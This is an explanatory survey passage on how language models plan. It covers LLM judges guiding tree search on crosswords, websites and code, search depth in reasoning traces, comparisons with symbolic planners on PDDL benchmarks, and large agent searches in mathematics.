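In the crossword experiment, GPT-4 was an unreliable judge, but the program did much better with its judgments than without them. The program filled in a 5 × 5 grid word by word, and went back when GPT-4 judged that some remaining clue had become impossible to answer. It reached the solutions of seven of the 20 puzzles but returned the wrong grid for three of them, so it solved only four. GPT-4 also rejected correct grids that contained rare words, such as "agend", which it judged to be a misspelling of "agenda". When the program ignored GPT-4's rejections, it reached the solutions of three puzzles it had otherwise missed, but the share of correct words in its final answers fell from 60% to 41.5%.

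### Tree search on websites

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, used the same division of labour for agents that operate websites. A typical task is to find the cheapest red Toyota under a certain price on a copy of a classified-ads site. The search runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o suggests a next action 20 times, and the program keeps up to five of the most frequent suggestions.
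2. The program carries out these actions on the site, so no model has to predict their results.
3. GPT-4o judges the resulting pages from screenshots. A finished task scores 1, a page on the way to success 0.5 and a failure 0. The program averages 20 such verdicts.
4. The program continues from the most promising page. To go back, it restarts the site and repeats the actions that led to the earlier page.
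5. After 20 pages, or once a score is high enough, the agent commits to the best page found.

Adding search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks that involve images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. The search can require up to 20 times as many model calls. It relies on being able to undo actions, and an order placed on a real site can rarely be undone.

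Koh and colleagues then kept the search fixed and changed the judge, using 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks.

| Judge | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one verdict per page | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a smaller open model, 20 verdicts | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5 verdicts | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 verdicts | 37.0% |
| The true outcome | 43.5% |

A judge that always recognised success would have raised the success rate by 6.5 percentage points. The other 56.5% of tasks failed even with such a judge, presumably because the search never reached a solution within its limits of five actions and 20 pages. Finding good actions was therefore a bigger problem here than recognising success. But the true outcome doesn't measure partial progress, so a judge with exact action values might have guided the search to more solutions.

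### How accurate the judge has to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tests when search helps by simulating judges of different quality. CodeLlama-13B, an open model, wrote programs that query a database or solve school arithmetic problems. The simulated judge took each program's true score s, between 0 and 1, and returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise.

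The researchers compared three ways of using the judge. Re-ranking generates several complete programs and picks the one with the best score. Iterative correction revises a complete program over several rounds. Tree search builds a program piece by piece and judges each new piece by completing the program in several ways. Tree search did worse than the other two when τ was 0.8 or less, but its performance rose sharply at 0.9 and it overtook them. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

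They then used real models as judges. The best judge for database queries was CodeLlama-13B with extra training and access to the results of running each program. Given one correct and one faulty program, it scored the correct one higher 88.5% of the time on Spider, a standard set of database questions, and 85.1% of the time on Bird, a harder set. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

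| Method | Spider | Bird |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no judge | 62.3% | 16.0% |
| Re-ranking, trained judge | 70.3% | 23.7% |
| Tree search, trained judge | 67.5% | 21.7% |
| Re-ranking, perfect judge | 71.0% | 27.0% |
| Tree search, perfect judge | 76.2% | 29.3% |

With the trained judge, tree search took longer than re-ranking and solved fewer problems. The analysis covered 61 problems from the two sets and the arithmetic task that re-ranking solved and tree search did not. Tree search failed on 35 of them because the judge scored a faulty program above a correct one, and on the other 26 because the search stopped before it found a correct program.

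Tree search is more sensitive to the judge than re-ranking is because it uses the judge's scores before programs are finished. A high score for a bad beginning can commit the search to that beginning, whereas re-ranking only compares finished programs.

The 90% threshold does not hold in every setting. In the experiments with websites, re-ranking whole attempts levelled off at about 30%. Tree search reached 32% with roughly the same computation and 37% with more, even though GPT-4o was far from a perfect judge. The search could go back after a bad action, and GPT-4o judged pages that the actions had actually produced.

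### Picking from many candidates

The accuracy a judge needs also depends on how rare good candidates are. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct candidates and a share f of faulty ones, and a program picks at random among those approved. The odds that its pick is correct are

(share correct / share faulty) × (0.9 / f).

If half of all candidates are correct and f is 10%, the odds that the pick is correct are 9 to 1. If only 1% are correct, the odds with the same judge are 1 to 11, so the pick is correct about 8% of the time. The next table shows the probability of getting a correct answer in the second case for different numbers of candidates.

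| Candidates | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 41% | 57% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 48% | 90% | 99.99% |

With ten candidates, the judges with false-approval rates of 1% or less perform almost equally well, because usually none of the ten is correct. With a thousand, at least one almost always is, so the result depends on the judge. A judge that approves 10% of faulty candidates gains nothing from seeing more than a hundred. In the block-stacking tests described earlier, GPT-4 approved 18.6% of faulty plans.

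Repeated judging can help. If the first judge's errors were independent and the program required three approvals, the false-approval rate would fall from 10% to 0.1%, and the judge would still approve 73% of correct candidates. With a thousand candidates, the final answer would then be correct 88% of the time. The gain that Koh and colleagues got from 20 verdicts per page probably came from the same effect. But repetition doesn't remove errors that a model makes every time, and GPT-4 might make such an error with "agend".

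### A better judge or a better proposer?

Yao and colleagues also ran the Game of 24 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one or both roles:

| | GPT-3.5 judges | GPT-4 judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 proposes | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-4 proposes | 64% | 74% |

Upgrading the judge adds 10 or 12 points, while upgrading the proposer adds 43 or 45.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, found the same pattern with open models. When Llama-3-70B proposed actions, the success rate was 33.4% with the much smaller Llama-3-8B as judge and 33.8% with Llama-3-70B as judge. When Llama-3-8B proposed actions, the success rate was only 1.9% even with the larger judge, slightly lower than when answering without search. A larger judge also made almost no difference in puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

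This is consistent with the finding that search depends on the judge. In the same study, success rose with the accuracy of a simulated judge, whichever model proposed the candidates. But the 70-billion-parameter model wasn't a much better judge than the 8-billion-parameter one. When a weaker model, Gemma-2B, judged Llama-3-70B's proposals, success in the Game of 24 fell to 10.8%, about the same as with ordinary chain of thought.

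The formula for the odds explains why a better proposer helps so much. When correct candidates are rare, doubling their share improves the odds about as much as halving the false-approval rate. A better proposer also makes it more likely that at least one candidate is correct.

### Board games, with the search outside or inside the model

In games, engines can supply enough training data to make a model a good judge. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on text records of positions in chess and other games. Game engines had scored the moves, as in the experiment by Ruoss and colleagues. The model lists the legal moves with their values and then names the best one. It also correctly predicted the position that follows a move for more than 99% of chess positions,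 even ones that would never occur in a real game.

In the researchers' external search, a program runs Monte Carlo tree search and asks the model for everything else, including the rules of chess. Ratings on the scale of their own tournament were as follows:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Model without search | 1367 |
| With 100 simulations | 1435 |
| With 500 simulations | 1592 |
| With 2,000 simulations | 1707 |
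| Stockfish at its highest level | 1990 |

The first 100 simulations added 68 points, equivalent to scoring about 60% against the model without search. With 2,000 simulations, the total gain was 340 points, equivalent to scoring about 88%. Each doubling beyond the first 100 added roughly 63 points. The model's values already contained the results of many Stockfish searches, but a new search from the current position still improved its choices. In this setting, the amount of search clearly limited how well the model played.

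For internal search, the researchers trained the model further on written-out search trees. In a single answer, it lists promising moves, the replies to them and their values, then carries the values back to the first move. In one position, the model at first gave the highest value to a losing move but found the only winning move after looking one step further. Its play improved as it wrote larger trees, with up to four options per position and two levels of look-ahead.

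A language model can therefore do both the judging and the searching itself, and benefit from the search. But this model learned from correct search trees whose values came from a strong engine. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to obtain good value estimates for general conversation, where no such engine exists.

### Search trees in written reasoning

Reasoning models also write about possible moves and replies, without such specialised training. To see whether this amounts to a search, Chen, Li and colleagues had 27 models play four-in-a-row against each other (*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, 2026). Players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4 × 9 board. The researchers analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose complete reasoning was available, which did not include GPT-5 or Claude.

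GPT-5 turned each piece of reasoning into a tree. The moves the model considered form the first level, the replies it expected form the second, and so on. GPT-5 was told to include only moves named in the text, and its trees closely matched those that people made for a test set.

The average maximum depth of the models' search trees ranged from 1 to 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves. Earlier research put human players at four to six, though it inferred these depths from the moves they chose. Models that wrote larger trees won more often, and so did one model when it had more room to reason. But breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted winning, and depth made no measurable difference when breadth was equal.

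The researchers then tested which rule best predicted a model's move from its tree. All the rules scored a position s with the same formula, h(s), which counts features such as two or three pieces in a row that could still become four.

- The full-tree rule applies h at the ends of the tree and works backwards, taking the maximum where the model moves and the minimum where its opponent does.
- The short-sighted rule applies h to the position right after each first move and ignores everything deeper.
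- A mixed rule gives the deeper part of the tree a weight γ between 0 and 1.

The short-sighted rule predicted moves better for every model tested. When the two main rules disagreed and one of them was right, the short-sighted rule was right in 1,236 cases and the full-tree rule in 512. In the mixed rule, the best value of γ was close to zero for every model.

To test which parts of the reasoning affected the choice of move, the researchers deleted passages from three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases, while deleting the longest discussion of another move almost never did. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in less than 5% of cases. Putting back the deeper analysis as well lowered that rate by at most 2.1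 percentage points.

The models' written reasoning thus affects their choices, but its deeper parts seem to matter little. The models generate continuations but don't use them to revise the value of the first move, a failure that lies between judging and searching.

The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. A model may reach a verdict through deeper analysis and state it in a paragraph about a move's immediate consequences, in which case deleting the analysis would change little. The trees omit replies the model didn't write down, so taking the minimum over replies is less reliable. A formula that counts open rows of three also has some look-ahead built in, because such a row threatens to win on the next move.

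Chen, Li and colleagues also suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible. If a model tracks the board less reliably with every imagined move, using values from deep in the tree could worsen its choice of move. The model that Schultz and colleagues trained was far less exposed to this problem because it tracked positions almost without error and had learned from examples how to carry values back to the first move.

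## How well language models plan now

In many tests, a model writes a complete plan and a program checks whether it works. Language models mostly failed such tests in 2023 and 2024, but by 2026 the best models matched specialised planning programs on large problems. The results don't show whether this success came from judging, searching or something else.

### The case that language models cannot plan

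Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 and earlier OpenAI models problems like those in the International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. Each prompt listed the possible actions, their effects, the initial state and the goal. GPT-4's plans worked about 12% of the time on average. Its results on problems described in ordinary English were as follows:

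| Problem | With one worked example | Without an example |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking three to five blocks | 34% | 35% |
| Delivering packages by truck and plane | 14% | 7.5% |
| Stacking blocks, misleading action names | 4% | 0.2% |
| Stacking blocks, random names | 2% | 0% |

Of 50 people who each received one of the ordinary block problems, 39 found a working plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. Training the older GPT-3 on 1,000 solved block problems raised its success rate only to about 20%. About 39% of GPT-4's block-stacking plans missed the goal even when the researchers ignored every precondition and every fact that an action deletes, so its errors were not only in the order of actions.

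The faulty plans were often useful as a starting point. LPG, a program that repairs plans, needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's block-stacking plan, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. When the names were misleading, GPT-4's plans gave no such advantage.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher who co-wrote the study, drew a general conclusion from such results. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. They give several reasons:

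- A model takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question is. Deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of premises can take any amount of time, but the model answers "yes" or "no" just as quickly as it would answer an easy question.
- Changing the names in a problem leaves its logic intact but ruins the models' performance. This suggests that they recall and adapt plans they have seen.
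- Models learn mostly from correct text and rarely from corrections, so there is no reason to expect their criticisms of a plan to be accurate.
- Reports of success often confuse knowledge about planning with plans. A model can write a plausible wedding plan because nobody executes it step by step. In other reports the goals don't interfere with each other, or a person keeps pointing out the mistakes.

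Kambhampati and colleagues dispute the argument that a knowledgeable model should be able to plan. They accept that models know a great deal about actions and their effects, but hold that assembling this knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with each other is a separate ability.

They therefore propose that a language model suggest plans and that sound verifiers check them and report any faults. Every plan such a system accepts is correct, but the system finds a correct plan only if the model eventually suggests one. Valmeekam and colleagues had already tried this on problems that GPT-4 had failed. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan-checking program VAL, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 block problems and 35 of 50 delivery problems, but only 5 of 50 block problems with misleading names.

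The constant-time argument applies to a single forward pass, but not to a model that writes a chain of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that asking for step-by-step reasoning changes the original question. That reply was reasonable when people had to supply worked examples of the reasoning and doing so raised GPT-4's success on block stacking by only a point or two. It is weaker for later models, which developers train to reason at length without such examples.

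The argument from names fitted the evidence in 2024. Claude 3 Opus, the best model in that year's tests, solved 59% of the ordinary block problems without an example and none of those with misleading names.

### Frontier models against planning programs

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. A domain is a kind of problem with its own set of actions. The earlier tests used at most five blocks and plans of up to 16 steps, whereas these problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

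Each model received the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't run a planning program. VAL, a plan checker, tested each plan, and any working plan counted, however long. The competing programs had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. The table shows how many problems each system solved, including in a second run where random strings replaced all names. The planning program in the table is Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for finding any working plan.

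| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini, random names | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 21 | 31 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 38 | 40 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 10 | 18 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collecting samples) | 31 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 10 |
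| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 27 | 34 | 21 |
| All 360 problems | 234 | 245 | 205 | 231 | 152 |

Two other planning programs, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204 problems. Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's improvement to its training on problems that require reasoning.

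Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is too small to show that it is the better planner. It solved 45 more problems than Scorpion Maidu in four domains and 34 fewer in the other four, and a net lead of 11 could easily arise by chance. The lead also comes entirely from Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six domains together, Gemini solved 156 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Even so, a system with no built-in planning algorithm came close to the best specialised programs, which there was little reason to expect in 2024.

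A language model can beat a search program on Spanner problems, in which an agent walks one way towards a gate and picks up spanners, each of which can tighten only one nut. The search program LAMA solved 15 of these problems. It relies on an estimate similar to h⁺, which leaves out the fact that using a spanner wears it out, so LAMA has no reason to pick up a second one. Anyone who understands the rules can see that the agent should take every spanner it passes, and an agent that does this has to compare possible futures for hardly any of its actions.

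### Strategies and long plans

Gemini's written reasoning contains strategies for particular domains and general problem-solving methods. In Blocksworld, it often puts every block on the table and then builds the towers. This strategy involves no difficult judgements and takes at most four actions per block, or up to 1,908 for 477 blocks.

The models wrote several working plans of more than 200 steps. To get 200 steps in a row right half the time, a model needs to be correct at each step with a probability of about

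0.5^(1/200) ≈ 99.65%.

This is a large improvement in carrying out a plan reliably, but it doesn't imply much look-ahead. GPT-5 produced the longest working plan, which had 1,729 steps. It was for Miconic, where a lift takes up to 470 passengers to their floors. Carrying them one at a time takes up to four actions each, or at most 1,880 in total, so a simple repeated routine could produce a plan of that length.

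Gemini's reasoning sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. At that limit, a 500-step plan has about 131 tokens of reasoning per step, which leaves little room to compare continuations in writing at every step. For long plans, the model must therefore rely heavily on strategies or on choices it makes without writing out the alternatives.

The weak results in these domains probably have different causes. In Sokoban, a careless push can make the goal unreachable, so a planner has to judge where each push could lead. Miconic has no such traps, and all three planning programs solved every problem in it. Gemini's nine failures there more likely come from losing track of details in very long plans. The same could be true of Rovers, where a plan has to coordinate up to 29 vehicles.

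These results don't show whether models can find the shortest plan, because any working plan counted. A high score therefore doesn't require accurate action values. Corrêa and colleagues expect planning programs to keep a decisive advantage in finding shortest plans, because no method that only generates text can guarantee that its plan is the shortest.

The comparison also doesn't account for computing resources or energy use. The planning programs typically solved problems within seconds on a single core with 8 GiB of memory. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 problems, has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planning programs.

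### What random names reveal

When random names replaced the meaningful ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems, a drop of 6%. GPT-5 solved 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer, while GPT-4.1 went from 20 to none. Meaningful names still help, but the best model no longer depends on them as GPT-4 did. It also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, which suggests that it had to work out relationships that familiar words would have made obvious.

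A model might recognise a problem by its structure even when the names are replaced with random ones. Gemini's reasoning shows that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport this way, for example by noticing that the rules describe pushing boxes on a grid, but it never identified the other four domains. Recognition was probably not the main reason for its success, because random names would then have hurt it much more in the domains it didn't recognise. It lost seven of 104 problems in the recognised domains and seven of 141 in the others.

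This is good evidence against the view that Gemini just retrieves plans it has seen. However, a model can recall a general strategy, such as dealing with one passenger at a time, and work out where it applies under unfamiliar rules. This is neither pure retrieval nor a search through possible futures.

Huang and colleagues found that larger models hardly improve at questions about possible futures, which seems to conflict with this rapid progress. The largest models, which they did not test, may be better at such questions, but a model with a good strategy can also plan without answering them. When models were explicitly asked to reason about which states are reachable and which facts every plan needs, most of the Qwen models did better on these questions, but all three Gemma 4 models did worse.

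### Why other tests give different results

Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, report that 58.3% of invalid plans break a rule at the first action. They take this as a sign that the models don't keep track of the state. The figure comes from a revised version of the paper and is based on eight models that the researchers ran between June and September 2026. These include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four small open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters.

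The figure is an average over very different conditions. Armony and colleagues used four kinds of prompt and five sets of problems. They also had to discard 5,479 of the 16,000 expected plans, because the model produced nothing, ran out of time or wrote something that the program could not read as a plan. On the harder set of block problems, the success rates of the three best-known models were as follows:

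| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL, one example | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| English, an example that tracks the state | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| English, one plain example | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| English, no example | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a model solves every problem in one format and none in another, its failures don't come from a lack of planning ability. With plain English prompts that included one example, all three models had identical averages, to two decimal places, on all twelve published measures, including how many changes their plans needed. The models come from three companies, so a fault in the prompts or in the program that read the answers seems a more likely explanation for these identical failures than coincidence. Since the failures count toward the 58.3%, the figure is a poor measure of how well the leading models plan.

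Results in PDDL were also uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem in the harder block set, consistent with its success on the much larger problems used by Corrêa and colleagues. But it solved only 28% of the three-block problems. It solved all of those problems in English when the example included state tracking, so the low PDDL score is unlikely to come from an inability to plan.

Other results from Armony and colleagues show the gap between allowed actions and useful ones. In a domain about operating satellites, when prompts asked models to track the state, 96% of the plans broke no rules, but only 17% reached the goal.

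*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared models that plan by themselves with a system in which the same model only translates the problem into PDDL. A planning program then finds the plan, and the model can correct its translation up to four times. The problems came from the 2022 test suite *PlanBench*.

| Problem | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planning program | Gemini 3 Flash alone |
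|---|---|---|---|
| Depots (moving crates) | 21% | 90% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% |
| Block stacking, misleading names | 33% | 100% | 97% |
| Logistics, misleading names | 7% | 100% | 98% |

GPT-5.4 could state the rules accurately enough for a program to solve nearly every problem, but it often failed to plan with those rules itself. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this kind of gap between knowing and planning. Not every language model has it, since Gemini 3 Flash planned almost perfectly by itself, even with misleading names.

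GPT-5.4's low scores may partly reflect how the researchers ran it. GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 77% on the same four sets without help, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4. The scoring was also less reliable than a check by VAL. GPT-5-mini compared each answer with a reference plan, so it may have marked down working plans that differed from the reference. When it scored the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the results for a set of problems varied by 6 to 10 percentage points.

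### Planning without formal rules

Everyday planning problems rarely come with a list of preconditions and effects. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 467 tasks for *PlanningBench* based on practical situations, such as staff rotas, delivery routes and the allocation of emergency supplies. Each task has a checklist of requirements, and another language model judges whether the plan meets them. The strongest model they tested, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, met 92% of the requirements but satisfied the whole checklist in only 63% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 88% of the requirements and satisfied the whole checklist in 53% of tasks.

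Zhao and colleagues interpret the difference between the two scores as a failure to combine locally correct decisions into a consistent plan. But small independent errors would produce the same pattern. If a model meets each of six requirements with a probability of 92.35%, it meets all six with a probability of

0.9235⁶ ≈ 62%.

About two thirds of GPT-5.4's faulty plans contained a wrong calculation or assignment, such as giving one person two jobs at the same time. Another 15% left out a requirement, and in 11% the model failed to track how the plan had changed. More reasoning helped somewhat, raising the share of completely correct plans from 58% at the medium setting to 63% at the highest.

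Models can also plan from pictures. *Plan-Bench* (2026), which is unrelated to the older test suite of nearly the same name, has 699 questions about physical environments. On the multi-step planning questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both did worse on spatial questions than on planning questions, so understanding the scene may be a bigger obstacle for them than planning.

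### Long tasks and large searches

Outside such tests, agents do long tasks whose steps nobody has specified. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

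A long task doesn't necessarily require deep planning. A programmer's day may consist of a hundred small problems, each ending with a test that passes or fails. An agent can run the tests, read the error messages and undo a bad change, so it can recover after misjudging an action. A task of the same length with no feedback until the end, or with mistakes that can't be undone, would be a stricter test of how well the agent judges its actions.

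Mathematics provides a more extreme example. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all the agents worked the whole time, they did about 100 years of continuous work.

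Checking a formal proof resembles checking a plan. A program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and its result is reliable. This makes it safe to generate a vast number of attempts, because the program will reject any wrong proof. But the check doesn't show whether an unproved intermediate claim is worth pursuing, so the agents still had to decide which claims to pursue.

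They could have succeeded with good judgement and few wasted attempts, or with poor judgement and a great many. Suppose each of 10,000 agents worked independently and had only one chance in 10,000 of finding the proof. The probability that at least one succeeded would still be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

People may also have helped choose the direction of the search. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If a person chooses the general approach, the agents have far fewer possibilities to judge.

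Repeating the search with fewer agents would help show which of these explanations is right, since the finished proof can't. If success depended on many independent attempts that were each unlikely to work, 1,000 agents would have only about a 10% chance in the example above. If the agents were good at recognising promising directions, a tenth as many would probably still find the proof, though it might take them longer.
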